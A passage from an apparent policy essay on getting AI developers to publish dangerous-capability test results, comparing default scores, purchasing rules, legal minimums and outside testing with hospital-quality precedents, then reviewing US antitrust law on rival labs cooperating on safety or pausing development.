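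The pool could require publication later, much as the surgeons' registry gave confidential feedback before it invited centres to publish. The main danger is that developers would share less in the meantime. The forum warns that companies limit what they share when taking part exposes them to reporting duties. A long delay would protect them better, but newer models might have replaced the tested ones by then.

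A rating body could instead give silent developers a public default score, as Leapfrog did with hospitals. This would make silence more costly, but only as far as buyers care about the score. A purchasing rule works differently, because a large customer could refuse to pay the full price to any developer that didn't publish. In the example:

| Pressure to publish | Threshold if buyers pay $1 a point | Threshold if buyers pay 20 cents a point |
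| --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical buyers only | 20 | 100 |
| Default score of 0, which buyers believe | 10 | 50 |
| Loss of $10 per customer for silence | 0 | 0 |

If buyers care little about harm to others, only half the developers publish, even when those that don't are given the lowest possible default score. It is also hard to choose a default for a dangerous-capability test. The harshest assumption is that a developer that doesn't publish has a highly capable model, which some customers might take as a recommendation. That assumption would also be false for a developer whose model is too weak to be dangerous.

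The $10 loss persuades every developer, even if buyers care little about safety. Medicare's payment cut had a similar effect on most hospitals. But few purchasers are as important to AI developers as Medicare is to hospitals. And no purchaser can apply such a rule to a model that a developer uses only internally, like the one behind most of the agents in the July incident.

A legal minimum can cover internal models too. It also means that a careful developer doesn't lose business by publishing something its rivals can hide. Developers would remain free to publish more, but they might treat the minimum as a ceiling. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to go beyond the legal requirements for cleaning exhaust gases. AI developers could stop at the legal minimum without any agreement if each saw no benefit in doing more.

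If outsiders run the tests, a developer can no longer choose a favourable test or publish only its best run. This resembles restaurant inspection more than HEDIS. The biosafety group SecureBio, for example, has published a report on GPT-5.5 independently of OpenAI. Anyone can question a released chatbot, but outsiders need the developer's help to test it without safeguards or before release, and a developer that dislikes the findings can offer less help next time. A law that guaranteed access would largely prevent this, so outside testing and a legal minimum would probably work better together than separately.

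### Can rivals legally cooperate on safety?

Some developers worry that working together on safety could break competition law. The US Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually condemn agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, whatever the motive. They judge most other agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks that testing each other's models and sharing incident reports are unlikely to raise serious problems. Agreements to stop developing a model are riskier because they restrict output. Felstead assesses four ways of pausing, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023:

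| What happens when a model fails a test | Antitrust risk |
| --- | --- |
| Each developer decides for itself whether to pause | Little |
| Developers pause under a contract with one another | Considerable |
| Developers pause because each has promised a shared auditor to do so | Uncertain, though the auditor's independence helps |
| Developers pause because a law requires it | None |

The most cautious people may be the developers' own lawyers. Just Security argues that the law is too unclear for them to let researchers contact counterparts at other companies about security, and that small companies have even fewer resources for legal checks. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for safety conversations. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disagreed, saying the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks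 and didn't need a waiver to do so, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

The lawyers had some reason for caution. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI), claiming that the companies had illegally agreed to slow development and so made paid subscriptions less valuable. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the case relies largely on an essay by Amodei calling for a slowdown and on rivals' public replies the same day. It is not clear that publicly agreeing with an essay forms a contract, but defending against even a weak lawsuit can be expensive.

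Competition officials mostly doubt that developers need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, also objected to letting a few companies write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

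American hospitals and insurers once had more official guidance than AI developers have now. According to DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, the Justice Department and FTC withdrew healthcare policies that had described some forms of information sharing as safe. An expert consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said companies in many industries had relied on one of those policies for nearly three decades. In December 2024, the agencies also withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Those guidelines had protected some groups with no more than 20 per cent of a market, but Felstead thinks this protection would have been little help to frontier developers.

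In February 2026 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission began asking the public what new guidance on collaboration should cover, and they later extended the deadline for replies to 21 May (Justice Department, *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment*, 2026). The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information* asked for a safe harbour for work on AI safety and security. A 2014 statement on cybersecurity offers a model, because it supported sharing technical details of threats but not prices or business plans. Developers can also describe a proposed project to the Justice Department and ask for a letter saying whether it would object.

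Congress could go further by extending an existing law on joint research. That law makes courts weigh a project's benefits and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that, but it doesn't protect agreements to restrict output. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Lawmakers had reportedly added it to the annual defence bill by September, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*.

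Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) preferred guidance to an antitrust exemption. Guidance is easier to change, but it can't stop customers or rivals from suing.

None of this gives developers a strong reason to refuse a shared test. Each could submit its model separately to an independent body, much as chip makers enter MLPerf, without discussing prices, release dates or what to do after a bad result. The rules of the test could still restrict competition. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that do this. If the largest developers wrote a test that cost millions of dollars to take, and customers insisted on it, a smaller company with a safe model could lose sales because it couldn't afford the test.
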